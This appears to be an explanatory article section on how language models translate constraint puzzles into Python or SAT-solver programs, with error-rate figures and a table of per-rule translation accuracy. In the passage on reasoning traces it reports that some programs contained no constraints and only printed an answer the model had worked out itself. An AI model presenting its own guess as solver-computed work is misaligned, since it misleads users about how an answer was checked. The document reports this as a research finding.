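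Writing programs also became less reliable as the number of constraints grew. The researchers left out the easy calendar problems and compared the fifth of problems that had the most constraints to the fifth that had the fewest. For the grid puzzles, they used the four difficulty levels instead. Even when the models could revise their Python programs, in 10 of 12 combinations they were less than half as accurate on the largest problems as on the smallest. Revision mostly helped when a program crashed or found no solution. It couldn't help when a program returned a wrong plan, because nothing indicated that the program needed revision.

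Amonkar and colleagues examined a sample of faulty programs by hand. Most errors in meaning were constraints the model wrote incorrectly, such as ending a time window at 16:00 instead of 18:00. Omitted constraints were much less common. The tasks involve times, places and durations, and a Python program must also contain a search method, so the results probably overstate how hard it is to translate plain if-then rules.

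Even a very low error rate per rule adds up in a large rule set. If a model translates each rule correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all m rules right with probability pᵐ. The table uses rule sets at the critical ratio.

| Variables | Rules | 99% accuracy per rule | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 51 | 60% | 95% | 99% |
| 20 | 85 | 43% | 92% | 99% |
| 50 | 213 | 12% | 81% | 98% |
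| 100 | 427 | 1% | 65% | 96% |

At 99.9% accuracy per rule, a model translates all 213 rules of a 50-variable problem correctly about 81% of the time. The share of correct answers would be somewhat higher, because many mistakes don't change the verdict. The 81% figure holds only if errors are independent, and they may not be. A model that always misreads a certain phrase will fail on every rule set that depends on that phrase and may do well on the rest.

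Translation still scales much better than search. Going from 12 to 50 variables only about quadruples the number of rules, while the number of possible assignments grows exponentially. If the model's accuracy per rule stays the same, the chance of a perfect translation falls only gradually. Amonkar and colleagues' results suggest that this accuracy may not stay the same in longer and more varied problems.

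### What success with a solver shows

A model that translates a rule set correctly has recognised the basic statements, the negations and the direction of each "if". GPT-4 Turbo could translate the menu puzzles into correct clauses, so trouble reading them is unlikely to be the main reason GPT-4 did badly on the same puzzles without a solver.

A model working on its own can still misread clauses. *SATQuest* (2025), a tool for generating satisfiability problems and checking answers, includes case studies in which models failed to apply the rule that a clause needs only one true literal, or mixed up positive and negative literals. A model that can translate a rule into a correct clause may still misread that clause during a long search.

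A high score with a solver doesn't show that a model has become better at inference, because the solver does the whole search, including the bookkeeping where R1 made mistakes.

It can also be unclear how much of the reasoning the solver did. Amonkar and colleagues found that reasoning models asked to write a program often tried to solve the problem themselves first. Fewer than half of the R1 reasoning traces they examined were mainly about the code. Some of the resulting programs contained no constraints and just printed an answer the model had already worked out, so a correct answer from them is evidence about the model's inference rather than its translation.

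When a company hides its model's reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether a separate search program contributed to the answer. Hazra and colleagues chose R1 for their main tests partly because its reasoning is visible.
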